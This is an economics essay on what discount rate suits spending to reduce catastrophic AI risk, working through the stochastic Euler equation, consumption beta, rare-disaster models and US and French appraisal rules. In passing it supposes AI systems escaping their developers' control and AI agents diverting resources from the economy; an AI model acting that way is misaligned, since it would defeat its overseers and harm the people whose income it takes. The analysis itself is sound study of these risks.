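# Discounting the benefits of reducing catastrophic AI risk: what the stochastic Euler equation does and does not justify

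## The argument for a low discount rate on AI safety

Economists use discounting to compare costs and benefits that fall in different years. They reduce the value of a future benefit for each year until it arrives, so a benefit of B dollars in t years has a present value of B/(1 + r)^t, where r is the annual discount rate. Governments use this calculation to assess roads, flood barriers and vaccine programmes. It also applies to AI safety, where people spend money or accept restraint now to make a later AI catastrophe less likely or less severe, which economists call mitigation. Because the costs come immediately and the benefits come years later, the comparison between them depends heavily on r.

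| Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 10 years | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | $905,000 | $742,000 |
| 5% | $614,000 | $231,000 |
| 20% | $162,000 | $4,200 |

At a discount rate of 1%, a government could sensibly pay up to $742,000 now for $1 million of benefit in thirty years, but at 20% it should pay less than $5,000. The gap is narrower over ten years, which may be the more relevant horizon for AI. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?*, the economist Charles Jones (2025) assumes the danger is ten years away in the main version of his model of AI extinction, and also tries values from five to twenty years. Even over ten years, a safety programme that costs $500,000 now and yields $1 million at the end is worth funding at 5% but not at 20%.

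According to one argument, the right discount rate for AI safety is close to the one in the top row of the table. In finance theory, the discount rate for a benefit is the rate on a perfectly safe investment if the benefit is as likely to arrive in good times as in bad. Proponents claim that AI catastrophes have nothing to do with whether times are good or bad, and that safe rates are low. Each step relies on a few ideas from welfare economics.

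### Wellbeing, goods and the value of a life

Discounting can apply to wellbeing itself or only to the goods that produce it. Discounting wellbeing means counting a toothache in 2056 as less bad than the same toothache today, purely because it comes later. Economists call the yearly rate of this discounting pure time preference, written δ here. The philosopher Toby Ord models the value of the long-term future by multiplying the wellbeing at each date by the number of people alive and by a discount factor, which shrinks exponentially under constant pure time preference. At 1% a year, wellbeing thirty years away counts for 74% of its full weight, while wellbeing five hundred years away counts for less than 1%. A small δ therefore makes little difference to a project that pays off within a few decades, but a large δ matters even over that period. *Principled Utility Discounting Under Risk* objects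 on moral grounds to any rate high enough to make the benefits of climate mitigation negligible, but favours a rate somewhat above zero.

Someone who gave all wellbeing equal weight would still have reason to discount goods. If people in 2056 are richer than people today, an extra $100 will add less to their wellbeing. This effect is called diminishing marginal utility. Let u(c) be the wellbeing, or utility, a person gets from consuming c. Marginal utility, u′(c), is the extra wellbeing from one more unit of consumption, and it falls as c rises. The consumption discount rate, r in the table, is the yearly markdown on future goods or money. It combines the effect of diminishing marginal utility with pure time preference and an adjustment for risk.

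Economists usually summarise how fast marginal utility falls with a single number, relative risk aversion, or γ, whose value is a judgement about people. The most common formula, constant-relative-risk-aversion utility, is u(c) = c^(1−γ)/(1−γ), or log c when γ is 1. Marginal utility is then c^(−γ). "Constant" means that a 1% rise in consumption lowers marginal utility by about γ percent for rich and poor alike. With γ at 2, the value Jones uses, doubling a person's consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a quarter, and halving it makes an extra dollar four times as valuable. *Hedging the Singularity* (2026), a model of how investors would price AI shares ahead of a sudden AI takeoff, sets γ at 4, so doubling consumption cuts the value of an extra dollar to a sixteenth.

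In most of these models, c is the consumption of a representative agent, an imagined consumer who stands in for the whole economy and consumes the average amount. This simplification makes the mathematics manageable but leaves out all differences between people.

The argument so far leaves out the value of staying alive. Marginal utility measures the benefit of one more dollar of goods to someone who is alive to enjoy it, but an AI catastrophe may kill people. For risks to life, economists use the value of a statistical life (VSL): the money people give up for a small cut in their risk of death, divided by the size of the cut. Suppose 10,000 people each face a 1-in-10,000 risk of dying and each would pay $1,420 to eliminate it. Together they would pay $14.2 million to prevent, on average, one death, so their VSL is $14.2 million. The US Department of Transportation uses this figure for analyses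 with a base year of 2025, up from $9.1 million for 2012. The name misleads people. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stresses that it does not put a dollar value on individual lives, and that its estimates concern what people will pay for small reductions in risk.

The VSL can also be written in terms of utility. Take a person who dies with probability π, and who gets u(c) if alive and nothing if dead. Expected utility is (1 − π)u(c). A small rise in π lowers expected utility by u(c) per unit of added risk, and each extra dollar raises it by about u′(c), so the compensation needed is roughly u(c)/u′(c) per unit of risk. The economist Danial Lashkari gives this ratio for the VSL in *Discussion of "How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?"*. The ratio depends on the level of utility as well as its slope, which creates a problem for the standard formula. With γ at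 2, utility is −1/c, which is negative however rich the person is, so death, with a utility of zero, would count as an improvement. Jones fixes this by adding a constant to the formula, which leaves marginal utility, and hence every trade-off between goods now and goods later, unchanged. With a VSL of about $10 million, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on AI risk is worthwhile in most scenarios.

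### The four premises

The argument for a low discount rate on AI safety combines standard asset-pricing results with a claim about AI, but no author appears to have published it in full. Economists who have made a cost-benefit case for AI safety have mostly done so by counting the lives it could save. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, estimate that Americans alive today face on average about a 1% risk of dying in a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI disaster within a decade. They argue that this risk alone justifies far more government spending, even if future generations count for nothing. Jones discounts future wellbeing by 1% a year and values survival using the value of a statistical life (VSL).

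The nearest published relative concerns climate change. Money and Banking's *Climate Finance* (2021), a blog post that summarises academic work on the subject, splits the discount rate into the risk-free rate and a premium that depends on how a project's payoff moves with consumption, and concludes that the rate for climate mitigation should be low. The stakes are familiar: $1 of benefit in 25 years is worth 18 cents today at 7%, and 78 cents at 1%. Carried over to AI, the reasoning takes this form:

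1. The stochastic Euler equation gives the right discount rate for a public project.
2. By that equation, a benefit that is uncorrelated with marginal utility takes the risk-free rate.
3. AI catastrophes are uncorrelated with consumption, and so the benefits of preventing them are uncorrelated with marginal utility.
4. The risk-free rate is low.

It follows that the benefits of AI safety deserve a low discount rate.

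The stochastic Euler equation in premise 1 describes a person who saves optimally under uncertainty, having shifted consumption between now and later until no further small shift would help. It implies that the price of a small future payoff is the expected value of the payoff times the marginal utility of a dollar when it arrives, discounted for pure time preference and divided by the marginal utility of a dollar today. Premise 1 extends this rule from private savings to public spending, which is orthodox in theory. Gollier (2025), in *The Welfare Cost of Ignoring the Beta*, holds that any sensible system of valuation should put a lower value on projects that add more to aggregate risk, but observes that most public institutions use a discount rate that ignores a project's risk profile. The premise also assumes that the saver will be around to receive the payoff and that the project is too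 small to change the economy's overall path much.

A small example shows how premise 2 works. Suppose average consumption in ten years is equally likely to be the same as today or 50% higher. Set γ at 2 and ignore pure time preference. An extra dollar in the stagnant future is worth a full dollar of today's money, and an extra dollar in the rich future is worth 1/1.5², or 44 cents. Now compare four projects, each of which pays $100 on average:

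| What the project pays | Value today |
|---|---|
| $100 for certain | $72 |
| $200 only if the economy stagnates | $100 |
| $200 only if the economy grows | $44 |
| $200 on the toss of a coin | $72 |

The coin has no connection with the economy, so the gamble is worth as much as the certain $100. A benefit can be very uncertain and still be discounted at the risk-free rate. This makes the premise attractive for AI safety, where nobody can be sure that a given programme will prevent anything. The rate changes if the benefit tends to be larger when people are rich or when they are poor. Economists measure that tendency with the consumption beta, which is the percentage change in a project's benefit associated with a 1% change in aggregate consumption. A positive beta raises the discount rate above the risk-free rate, and a negative beta lowers it below.

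Premise 3 amounts to the claim that mitigation of AI risk has a beta of zero. The claim has to concern the benefit of mitigation, which exists only in futures where a catastrophe would otherwise have happened. It has some initial appeal because whether a powerful AI system escapes its developers' control presumably depends on how they built and trained it, and it is hard to see how next year's recession or boom would affect that. But how much people consume in those futures is a separate question from what caused the catastrophe. Also, because marginal utility is a nonlinear function of consumption, a benefit that is uncorrelated with consumption can still be correlated with marginal utility. The argument therefore needs the benefit to be statistically independent of consumption, which is the charitable reading of premise 3.

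Climate economists have had the same dispute over how the benefits of mitigation correlate with consumption. Money and Banking describes two schools, neither of which assumes that the correlation is zero. One, which includes William Nordhaus, expects climate damage to be worst when growth has been strong, since growth brings pollution. On this view, the benefits of mitigation come in prosperous times and should be discounted at a rate above the risk-free one. The other, following Robert Barro and Martin Weitzman, expects damage severe enough to reduce consumption, so mitigation works like insurance and its benefits should be discounted at a rate below the risk-free one, possibly a negative rate. The post treats the choice between them as an empirical matter and cites evidence from coastal property prices in favour of the insurance view.

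For premise 4, the same post put safe interest rates over a few decades at 1% to 2%, as of 2021. The real interest rate can also be calculated from the textbook rule in Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), which in the notation above is r = δ + γg, where g is the growth rate of consumption. With δ at 1% and γ at 2, the rate is 1% with no growth, 5% with growth of 2% a year, and 21% with growth of 10% a year, which some people expect from advanced AI. These are close to the three rows of the opening table.

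### Four kinds of AI catastrophe

"AI catastrophe" covers events that leave consumption in very different states, so premise 3 can support a single discount rate only if it holds for each of them.

Some catastrophes would leave survivors who consume less. The economist Justin Wolfers (2026), in *What's a Few Trillion Between Friends?*, worries about a system that could bring down a power grid or develop a biological weapon. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (2026) models a less dramatic route, in which each addition to AI capacity leads AI agents to divert more resources. This diversion raises the probability of a common loss, an event in which the economy loses part of its income. Private investors ignore their own effect on this probability when they decide how much capacity to install.

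The loss might instead strike a world that AI has already made rich. People who fear advanced AI tend to expect both wealth and a risk of catastrophe from it. Matthew Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I.*, reports that their investment advice is mostly bullish, such as buying Nvidia shares, because they believe AI will transform the economy and see extinction as a further risk. If consumption first triples and a catastrophe then destroys a third of it, the victims suffer an enormous loss but are still twice as rich as people today.

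A catastrophe could also ruin some people while average consumption holds steady or rises. In the main calibration of *Hedging the Singularity*, an AI takeoff raises aggregate consumption by 50% but lowers the consumption of the household at the centre of the model by 25%, because that household's share of the total halves. Wolfers expects that in an unregulated market most of the gains from AI would go to whoever owns the scarce inputs, conceivably a single person. Lashkari asks whether an existential catastrophe has to end in death, and lists mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of the fulfilment people find in work, which might not show up in anyone's consumption.

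Finally, everyone might die. Jones's model covers only this case, as a one-time risk that ends the representative agent's life. *Hedging the Singularity* gives extinction its own probability, separate from the probability of a takeoff. Whether anyone survives matters more here than how many people die, because survivors would still consume something. Shulman and Thornley define a global catastrophe as any event that kills at least 5 billion people, and they expect the world population to stay below 9 billion until 2035. Such a catastrophe could therefore leave more than 3 billion survivors.

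## Deriving the discount rate from the stochastic Euler equation

Premises 1 and 2 both rest on the stochastic Euler equation. Its short derivation shows which features of the future the equation takes as given. An AI catastrophe could change some of these features.

### Moving a small amount of consumption

Take a person who consumes c₀ today and an uncertain amount c_t at a later date t. Several states of the world are possible at that date, each with its own probability and its own level of consumption. The person's expected wellbeing is

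u(c₀) + e^(−δt) E[u(c_t)],

where E is the probability-weighted average over the states and e^(−δt) is the markdown for pure time preference. (Rates in this derivation compound continuously, which simplifies the algebra and makes little difference at low rates.)

Suppose an asset costs p dollars today and pays X dollars at date t, where X can differ from state to state. If the person buys a small quantity ε, consumption falls by εp today and rises by εX later. The purchase costs about εp·u′(c₀) in wellbeing today and brings an expected gain of about ε·e^(−δt) E[u′(c_t)X]. The person would buy more if the gain exceeded the cost, and less if it fell short. Someone who has already saved optimally has no reason to do either, so the two must be equal:

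p·u′(c₀) = e^(−δt) E[u′(c_t)X].

This is the stochastic Euler equation. Gluzberg and Katz (2018), in *Planetary boundaries of consumption growth*, reach it by the same route with a government in place of the saver. The government cuts consumption briefly to pay for a project, and the fair price is the one at which the later dividends exactly make up for the cut. Dividing both sides by u′(c₀) gives a more convenient form:

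p = E[MX], where M = e^(−δt) u′(c_t)/u′(c₀).

M is the stochastic discount factor, the value in today's money of one extra dollar in a given state. It is higher in states where people are poorer.

The derivation assumes that buying the asset changes how much the person consumes in each state but not the probability of each state. It also assumes that the person is alive in every state, because u′(c_t) has no meaning for someone who cannot consume.

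Much AI safety spending, however, is meant to change probabilities. If spending shifts the probability π_s of each state s, expected wellbeing at date t changes by the sum over states of (dπ_s/dε)·u(c_s). That sum depends on the level of utility, whereas the Euler equation contains only marginal utility. The difference matters little when losses are small. Suppose a programme removes a 1-in-1,000 chance of an accident that would cost each person $100. For someone who consumes $50,000 a year, this is almost the same as owning an asset that pays $100 in the one case in a thousand where the accident would have happened, because losing $100 hardly changes the person's marginal utility. Treating the programme as such an asset is no longer accurate when the loss is large enough to change marginal utility a great deal, or when the accident kills the person.

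Where the equation does hold, premise 2 follows from a standard identity. The average of a product equals the product of the averages plus the covariance:

p = E[MX] = E[M]E[X] + Cov(M, X).

A payoff of $1 in every state costs E[M], so E[M] is the risk-free discount factor, e^(−r_f·t), where r_f is the risk-free rate. If a payoff has zero covariance with M, its price is its expected value times that same factor. Premise 2 therefore follows from premise 1.

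In the earlier example, E[M] was 0.72 and each of the four projects paid $100 on average, so the first term of the identity was $72 for all of them. The covariance term added $28 for the project that paid only in a stagnant economy, subtracted $28 for the one that paid only in a growing economy, and was zero for the coin toss.

The expected benefit, E[X], already includes the chance that a safety programme fails. If a programme has a 10% chance of averting $1 billion of damage, its expected benefit is $100 million, and the risk-free rate applies to that figure. Analysts who also raise the discount rate because the programme might fail count the same uncertainty twice.

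### The formula for lognormal growth

When the covariance is zero, the correct discount rate is the risk-free rate. Consumption growth determines how high that rate is and how much higher the rate would be for a benefit that moves with the economy. The usual assumption is that the logarithm of consumption rises each year by a normally distributed amount with mean μ and standard deviation σ, independently of other years, so consumption is lognormally distributed.

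Let the benefit X be proportional to consumption raised to the power b, which makes b the consumption beta. With constant relative risk aversion, M over one year is e^(−δ)(c₁/c₀)^(−γ). The only other ingredient is a property of the normal distribution: if z is normal with mean m and variance s², the average of e^z is e^(m + s²/2). Leaving out the constant of proportionality, which cancels, this gives

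E[X] = e^(bμ + ½b²σ²)

p = E[MX] = e^(−δ + (b−γ)μ + ½(b−γ)²σ²).

The discount rate r is the rate that turns the expected benefit into the price, so it equals the logarithm of E[X]/p. Subtracting the second exponent from the first leaves

r = δ + γμ − ½γ²σ² + bγσ².

*Guide de l'évaluation socioéconomique des investissements publics* (Gostner and Ni, 2023), the French government's manual for appraising public investment, sets out the same formula. The first term is pure time preference, and γμ is the wealth effect, the part of the rate that comes from diminishing marginal utility.

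The third term, −½γ²σ², reflects precaution. A fall in consumption raises marginal utility more than an equal rise lowers it. With γ at 2, a 10% fall makes an extra dollar worth 23% more, while a 10% rise makes it worth 17% less. Uncertainty about growth therefore raises the average value of a future dollar, and people want to save more. The last term, bγσ², is the risk premium, which has the same sign as the project's beta.

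A typical set of values is δ = 1%, γ = 2, μ = 2% and σ = 2%:

| Term | Contribution to the rate |
|---|---|
| Pure time preference, δ | 1.00% |
| Wealth effect, γμ | 4.00% |
| Precaution, −½γ²σ² | −0.08% |
| **Risk-free rate** | **4.92%** |
| Risk premium for a beta of one, γσ² | 0.08% |
| **Rate for a beta of one** | **5.00%** |

With these numbers, the argument about correlation hardly matters. If the benefits of AI safety had a beta of zero instead of one, the discount rate would be 0.08 percentage points lower and a benefit thirty years away would be worth 2.4% more. Four-fifths of the rate comes from expected growth, which does not depend on the project. A rate of 4.92% is also far above the 1% that makes long-term safety spending look so attractive.

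### The equity premium puzzle and rare disasters

The risk premium in financial markets is far higher. Gollier, van der Ploeg and Zheng (2023), in *Economic experts recommend using project-specific discount rates*, give the American equity premium, the extra yearly return on shares over safe assets, as 6.4% for 1889 to 2010. Share returns move more than one-for-one with the economy, so the premium per unit of beta is smaller. Gollier takes the beta of shares to be about 3 and uses a premium of 2.2% per unit of beta, which is still 27 times the 0.08% in the table.

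This mismatch is the equity premium puzzle. Consumption in rich countries is so stable from year to year that people with ordinary risk aversion should demand only a small extra return for holding shares rather than safe assets, yet over the last century they received a large one.

Higher risk aversion does not fix the formula. With σ at 2%, γ would have to be 55 to produce a premium of 2.2%. A 10% fall in consumption would then make an extra dollar about 330 times as valuable, and the wealth effect would push the risk-free rate to about 50%. Actual safe rates have been far lower, with the bills Gollier uses returning an average of 0.88% since 1950.

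Gostner and Ni instead keep γ at 2 and find that a premium of 2% would require annual growth to have a standard deviation of 10%. Annual growth in French income per head had a standard deviation of about 6% between 1820 and 2016, a period that includes both world wars, and of about 1.5% after 1973.

The economist Robert Barro attributed the problem to the normal distribution, which makes economic collapses almost impossible. He used the disasters of the twentieth century to estimate the chance of a collapse at 1.7% a year. A simple version of his idea keeps the values from the table but adds a 1.7% chance each year that consumption falls by 40%. With γ at 2, an extra dollar after such a fall is worth 2.8 times as much as before it. A safe asset still pays after the fall, so investors accept a low return on it. A payoff with a beta of one shrinks by 40% when people most need money, so investors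 demand a higher return.

The risk-free rate drops from 4.9% to about 1.9%, and the premium for a beta of one rises from 0.08 to about 1.25 percentage points. With γ at 3, the rate is about 0.8% and the premium about 2.4 points, close to the values Gollier tries to match.

Nearly all of this comes from the deepest disasters. If each disaster cut consumption by only 20%, the premium with γ at 2 would be 0.27 points. Deep collapses are also the hardest to estimate because there have been few of them. Gollier tunes the disasters in the model until it reproduces observed rates, so its good fit does not independently confirm Barro's theory. Still, the theory reconciles low safe rates with a high price of risk without requiring implausibly high risk aversion, and the French government based its official discount rates on it.

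The value of a zero beta therefore depends on which premium the analyst accepts. The next table compares two benefits of equal expected size, one with a beta of zero and one with a beta of one.

| Source of the premium | Premium per unit of beta | Extra value of the zero-beta benefit, 10 years away | 30 years away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal formula | 0.08% | 0.8% | 2.4% |
| Same formula with 40% disasters | 1.25% | 13% | 45% |
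| French official rule | 2.0% | 22% | 82% |
| Gollier | 2.2% | 25% | 93% |

Advocates of a low rate need to take the risk-free rate and the covariance from the same model. In the lognormal formula, covariance can be ignored, but the risk-free rate is nearly 5%. In a model with rare disasters, the risk-free rate is low (at least before any change in growth from AI) because of the states in which the economy collapses. The discount rate for AI safety then depends most on whether its benefits come in those states, and an AI catastrophe that shrank the economy would be one of them.

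### Can governments ignore risk?

The derivation concerns a saver, and premise 1 applies it to governments. In 1970, Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind gave the classic reason for treating governments differently. As Gollier quotes them, "the government invests in a greater number of diverse projects" than private investors, so it can pool risks much better. Many people concluded that governments should discount every public project at the risk-free rate. If they were right, governments should discount AI safety projects at that rate, and no one would need to defend premise 3.

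Suppose a project gains or loses $1 billion on a coin toss, and a government spreads the result over 100 million taxpayers who each consume $50,000 a year. Each taxpayer gains or loses $10. With γ at 2, each would pay about a fifth of a cent to avoid the gamble, or $200,000 in total. Doubling the number of taxpayers would halve that total, so for a large enough population the cost of the risk is close to zero.

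Now suppose the project gains $1 billion in good years, when everyone is $1,000 better off than average, and loses $1 billion in bad years, when everyone is $1,000 worse off. Each taxpayer still gains or loses only $10, but would now pay about 40 cents to avoid the risk, or $40 million nationwide. Spreading the risk over more taxpayers does not reduce this total, because they all have bad years at the same time.

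Arrow and Lind acknowledge this in another passage that Gollier quotes, where they make their result depend on a project's returns "being independent of other components of national income". This is the zero-beta condition. A government that uses their theorem to justify discounting AI safety at the risk-free rate must therefore first establish something very like premise 3. Pooling risk across taxpayers also helps least against a global catastrophe, which strikes all of them at once.

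### The cost of using one rate for everything

Gollier estimates what an economy loses when it ignores beta. Projects in the model differ in their expected return and their sensitivity to an economy-wide factor. Expected returns average 3% with a standard deviation of 2%, and sensitivities average 1 with a standard deviation of 0.5. Identical investors, who live forever and have a γ of 3, decide each year how much to consume and which projects to fund. Each project can absorb only a limited amount of capital, and total wealth would cover at most half of them.

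Gollier includes Barro's disasters and sets the parameters so that the model roughly reproduces the observed safe rate, the risk premium, consumption growth and the spread of betas across 49 American industries. Among those industries, healthcare has a beta of 0.02 and printing and publishing has a beta of 2.35.

Investors who behave optimally fund a project if its expected return exceeds 0.86% plus 2.22% times its sensitivity. Gollier replaces this rule with a single discount rate for all projects and measures the welfare loss as an equivalent permanent cut in consumption.

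| Investment rule | Projects funded | Volatility of consumption growth | Welfare loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate rises with sensitivity | 48.6% | 2.76% | none |
| Everyone uses the average cost of capital, 3.06% | 48.7% | 3.46% | 15% |
| One investor uses 3.08% while the rest behave optimally | 48.4% | 3.44% | 27% |
| Everyone uses the risk-free rate, and 60% of approved projects get money | 49.1% | 5.81% | 45% |

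Using a single rate changes which projects get funded but barely changes how many. Investors take on too many projects that pay well in booms and too few that hold their value in a slump, so consumption swings more from year to year. The worst result comes from discounting every project at the risk-free rate, as the popular reading of Arrow and Lind recommends. So many projects then pass the test that the economy cannot fund them all, and Gollier has to assume that a lottery decides which ones go ahead. If the lottery funds 80% of approved projects, the loss is 27%.

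These percentages overstate the losses from bad rules in government, because everyone in the model follows the rule with all their wealth, whereas a public appraisal guide governs only part of a country's investment. Officials who had to ration money would also presumably do better than a lottery. When Gollier varies the other parameters, the loss to the lone investor ranges from 9% to 50%, though the alternative values fit the data less well.

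The direction of the error is more certain than its size, but what it implies for AI safety depends on the beta of safety benefits. If that beta is zero, a government that discounts the benefits at 3.06% instead of 0.86% undervalues those that arrive in thirty years by almost half. Gollier's argument for discounting low-beta projects at a low rate is therefore also a reason to estimate the beta.

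Premise 1 is easier to defend as advice than as a description of how people invest. Gollier cites evidence that returns on shares rise less steeply with beta than the theory predicts, which suggests that private investors also undervalue safe projects. Cherbonnier and Gollier (2023), in *Fixing Our Public Discounting Systems*, defend risk-adjusted rates on normative grounds and note that evaluators would need only one additional number, the income elasticity of a project's net benefit.

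Gollier and colleagues surveyed 948 economists, and three-quarters wanted discount rates to reflect a project's risk. But the risk adjustments they recommended were much smaller than market prices imply. The average recommended rate was 3.38% for railways, whose benefits rise in booms, and 2.30% for a risk-free project. For climate mitigation it was 2.28%, almost the same as the risk-free rate, even though the direction of mitigation's correlation with consumption is disputed. One explanation Gollier and colleagues offer is that respondents think public attitudes to risk should come from ethical and practical judgement rather than financial markets.

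### What governments do

Few governments follow the theory. The United Kingdom applies a single standard rate. The Netherlands still uses a rough version of risk adjustment, with a general rate of 2.25%, a lower one for fixed costs and a higher one for benefits that depend strongly on the state of the economy. Norway adjusted for risk from 1997 to 2012, with rates between 3.5% and 8%, and then switched to a flat 4%. According to Gollier, an official report had concluded that evaluators had too much discretion over project-specific risk and could choose assumptions that favoured interested parties. The same worry applies to AI safety, where anyone who wants the programme funded has a motive to declare its beta zero and nobody has data to contradict them.

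The United States briefly adopted a different method, which adjusts the benefit for risk and leaves the discount rate alone. The 2023 edition of Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guide to assessing regulations, told agencies to discount certainty equivalents at 2%. A certainty equivalent is the guaranteed sum that people would value as much as the uncertain benefit. In the earlier example, the project that pays $200 only if the economy grows has a certainty equivalent of $62, and discounting that at the risk-free rate gives the same $44 as before. Under the 2003 edition, which the 2023 edition briefly replaced, agencies use rates of 3%, based on government debt, and 7%, based on the average return on private capital. That average return includes a reward for risk, whether or not the regulation is risky.

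A companion guide, Circular A-94, allowed agencies that had not made this adjustment to use 3.1%, which was the 2% safe rate plus an average risk premium. This applied the same premium to all such projects.

Some specialists thought the new American rates were too low. Cordes had reviewed the draft, which proposed 1.7%, and objected that the budget office had averaged interest rates over years when monetary policy was deliberately holding them down (*Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, 2026). Cordes preferred a default of about 3%, within a range running from 2% up to 4% or 5%. Premise 4 is open to the same objection if its evidence comes from bond yields in those years.

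The 2023 circular applied to proposed rules from March 2024 (*Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4*). In January 2025 an executive order directed the budget office to bring back the 2003 version, which it did on 12 February (White House 2025, *Unleashing Prosperity Through Deregulation*). In April the office's director revoked the 2023 version of the companion guide, Circular A-94, and restored the one from 1992 (Vought 2025, *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*). The office issued new A-94 rates in March 2026, but they apply only to decisions such as whether to lease or buy, not to regulations or public investment (OMB 2026). American agencies that assess AI rules therefore again use discount rates of 3% and 7%, with no adjustment for a project's beta.

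According to Gollier, France is the only country that requires each project's discount rate to be based on its beta. Gostner and Ni give the rule for the period up to 2070 as 1.2% plus 2% times beta. The rate for long-distance passenger transport, which has a provisional beta of 1.7, is therefore 4.6%. Evaluators who do not know a project's beta must assume it is one, which gives 3.2%. In May 2025, the Haut-commissariat à la Stratégie et au Plan's *Avis du CS ESE sur la valeur de l'action pour le climat* still referred to 3.2% as the official rate.

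A strong enough insurance effect makes the French rate negative. According to the minutes of an expert committee, France Stratégie's *Réunion plénière du 15 mai 2023* (2023), this happens when beta is below −0.6, and a benefit then counts for more the later it arrives. Some members found this troubling, and others pointed out that betas are hard to estimate well, especially for the distant future.

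The choice of rule matters a great deal for a benefit that is thirty years away and has a true beta of zero:

| Rule | Discount rate | Value today of $1 million in 30 years |
|---|---|---|
| France, if the evaluator can show that beta is zero | 1.2% | $699,000 |
| United States, 2023 circular | 2% | $552,000 |
| United States, 2003 circular, lower rate | 3% | $412,000 |
| France, if beta is unknown | 3.2% | $389,000 |
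| United States, 2003 circular, higher rate | 7% | $131,000 |

Under an earlier version of the French formula, most evaluators skipped the beta and used 4.5% for everything. Gollier (2022), in a set of conference slides titled *Taux d'actualisation intergénérationnel*, conceded that the approach had failed in France since 2012, partly because evaluators combined the official rate with their own inconsistent growth assumptions. Gollier proposes replacing betas with two scenarios for the economy, one normal and one under stress. The evaluator calculates the project's value in each scenario, using a discount rate suited to that scenario's growth, and then takes the probability-weighted average. This amounts to calculating E[MX] directly. It suits AI safety better than a beta does, because it is easier to say what a programme would achieve in a given scenario than to guess a correlation that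 cannot be estimated from data.

The closest official parallel to AI safety may be flood prevention, whose benefit is also avoided damage. French guidance from 2018 assumed that this benefit had a beta of zero and discounted it at the risk-free rate, then 2.5%. *Taux d'actualisation pour les projets de prévention d'inondation* (Maurice, Ni and colleagues, 2025) instead sets beta to one until better evidence is available, on the grounds that the damage a flood does depends on the state of the economy it strikes.

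The change raises the discount rate to 3.2%, but it also makes the expected damage grow with the economy, by 1.6% a year. The benefits, measured at today's income, therefore shrink by a net 1.6% a year, compared with 1.2% if beta were zero. Most of the apparent advantage of a zero beta disappears once the loss is allowed to grow with income. Maurice and colleagues say that confirming their figure would take a detailed study of past flood damage in France, and no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

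## Catastrophes that leave survivors with less

The claim that AI catastrophes are uncorrelated with consumption can mean that their causes are independent of the economy. For example, an AI system that escapes control may be no more likely to black out a country during a boom than during a recession. The claim can also mean that the benefits of prevention are independent of consumption, so that prevention helps as often when people are rich as when they are poor. Premise 3 uses the second meaning, but the usual defence of it argues for the first. If the blackout itself makes people poor, preventing it benefits people in exactly those futures where they would otherwise have been poor.

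### Independent causes, dependent benefits

Suppose people would consume y at some later date if nothing went wrong, and that a catastrophe with probability q would destroy a fraction L of it. Let D be 1 if the catastrophe happens and 0 if it does not, so that consumption is c_t = y(1 − L·D). Now grant the claim about causes in full: D is statistically independent of y. The covariance between the catastrophe and consumption is still

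Cov(D, c_t) = −q(1 − q)·L·E[y],

which is negative whenever the catastrophe destroys anything. The Euler equation uses c_t, what people actually consume, because that determines how much they need another dollar. With constant relative risk aversion, marginal utility after the catastrophe is (1 − L)^(−γ) times what it would have been. A project that pays a dollar only in the catastrophe is therefore worth

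(1 − L)^(−γ) / [1 − q + q(1 − L)^(−γ)]

times its risk-free valuation, meaning its expected payoff discounted at the risk-free rate. The business cycle, which enters only through y, has dropped out. The ratio is above 1 for any positive L, so the right discount rate is below the risk-free rate.

Arrow and Lind's condition for ignoring risk fails because the returns on a safety programme are avoided losses, and a large catastrophe takes those losses out of national income. Dietz et al. (2016) conclude that the discount rate for any policy that hedges a risk everyone shares should include a negative risk premium.

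*Climate Change and Long-Run Discount Rates* (Giglio, Maggiori and colleagues, 2021) includes a version of its model in which the probability of a climate disaster is constant, whatever the economy does. In that version, the discount rate for spending that limits the damage is below the risk-free rate at every horizon. The rate is also below the risk-free rate in the main model, where faster growth makes a disaster more likely. It rises above the risk-free rate only when the model adopts Nordhaus's view that damage is worst in good times.

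### A 1% chance that consumption halves

Suppose everyone consumes $50,000 a year today and will consume the same at a later date, except for a 1% chance that an AI catastrophe cuts consumption to $25,000. With γ at 2 and no pure time preference, an extra dollar after the catastrophe is worth $4 today, so a certain dollar at the later date is worth 0.99 × $1 + 0.01 × $4, or $1.03. The risk-free rate is slightly negative because a safe dollar also arrives in the catastrophe, when it is worth more.

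A small relief programme, perhaps a food reserve, would give each person $100 worth of goods after the catastrophe. Its expected payoff is $1 per person, which discounting at the risk-free rate values at $1.03. But the goods arrive only when a dollar is worth $4, so the programme's true value is $4.00 per person, 3.9 times the risk-free valuation.

A programme that lowers the probability from 1% to 0.9% saves each person $25 on average, and its risk-free valuation is $25.75. With γ at 2, utility is −1/c, and the utility lost in falling from $50,000 to $25,000 is equivalent to $50,000 valued at today's marginal utility. Reducing the probability by 0.1 percentage points is therefore worth $50 per person, or 1.9 times the risk-free valuation.

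The multiple is smaller because prevention closes the whole gap. The first dollar it restores goes to someone living on $25,000 and is worth $4, while the last brings that person back to $50,000 and is worth $1. The average is $2. Relief has the higher multiple only while it is small, because a reserve large enough to cover the entire loss would also average $2 per dollar paid out.

The multiples depend heavily on the size of the loss. These are for a 1% chance of catastrophe:

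| Loss of consumption | Small relief payment, γ = 2 | Small cut in probability, γ = 2 | Small cut in probability, γ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 1.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 3.9 | 1.9 | 4.1 |
| 75% | 13.9 | 3.5 | 7.9 |

Premise 3 is accurate enough for an accident that reduces people's consumption by a few percent, but it is badly wrong for losses as large as those people worry about from AI. As survivors' consumption falls towards zero, the multiple for relief keeps rising towards 100. When γ is 2, the multiple for a cut in probability peaks at about 5 for a loss of 90%. It then falls because the value of a safe dollar, which is also received in the catastrophe, grows even faster than the value of prevention.

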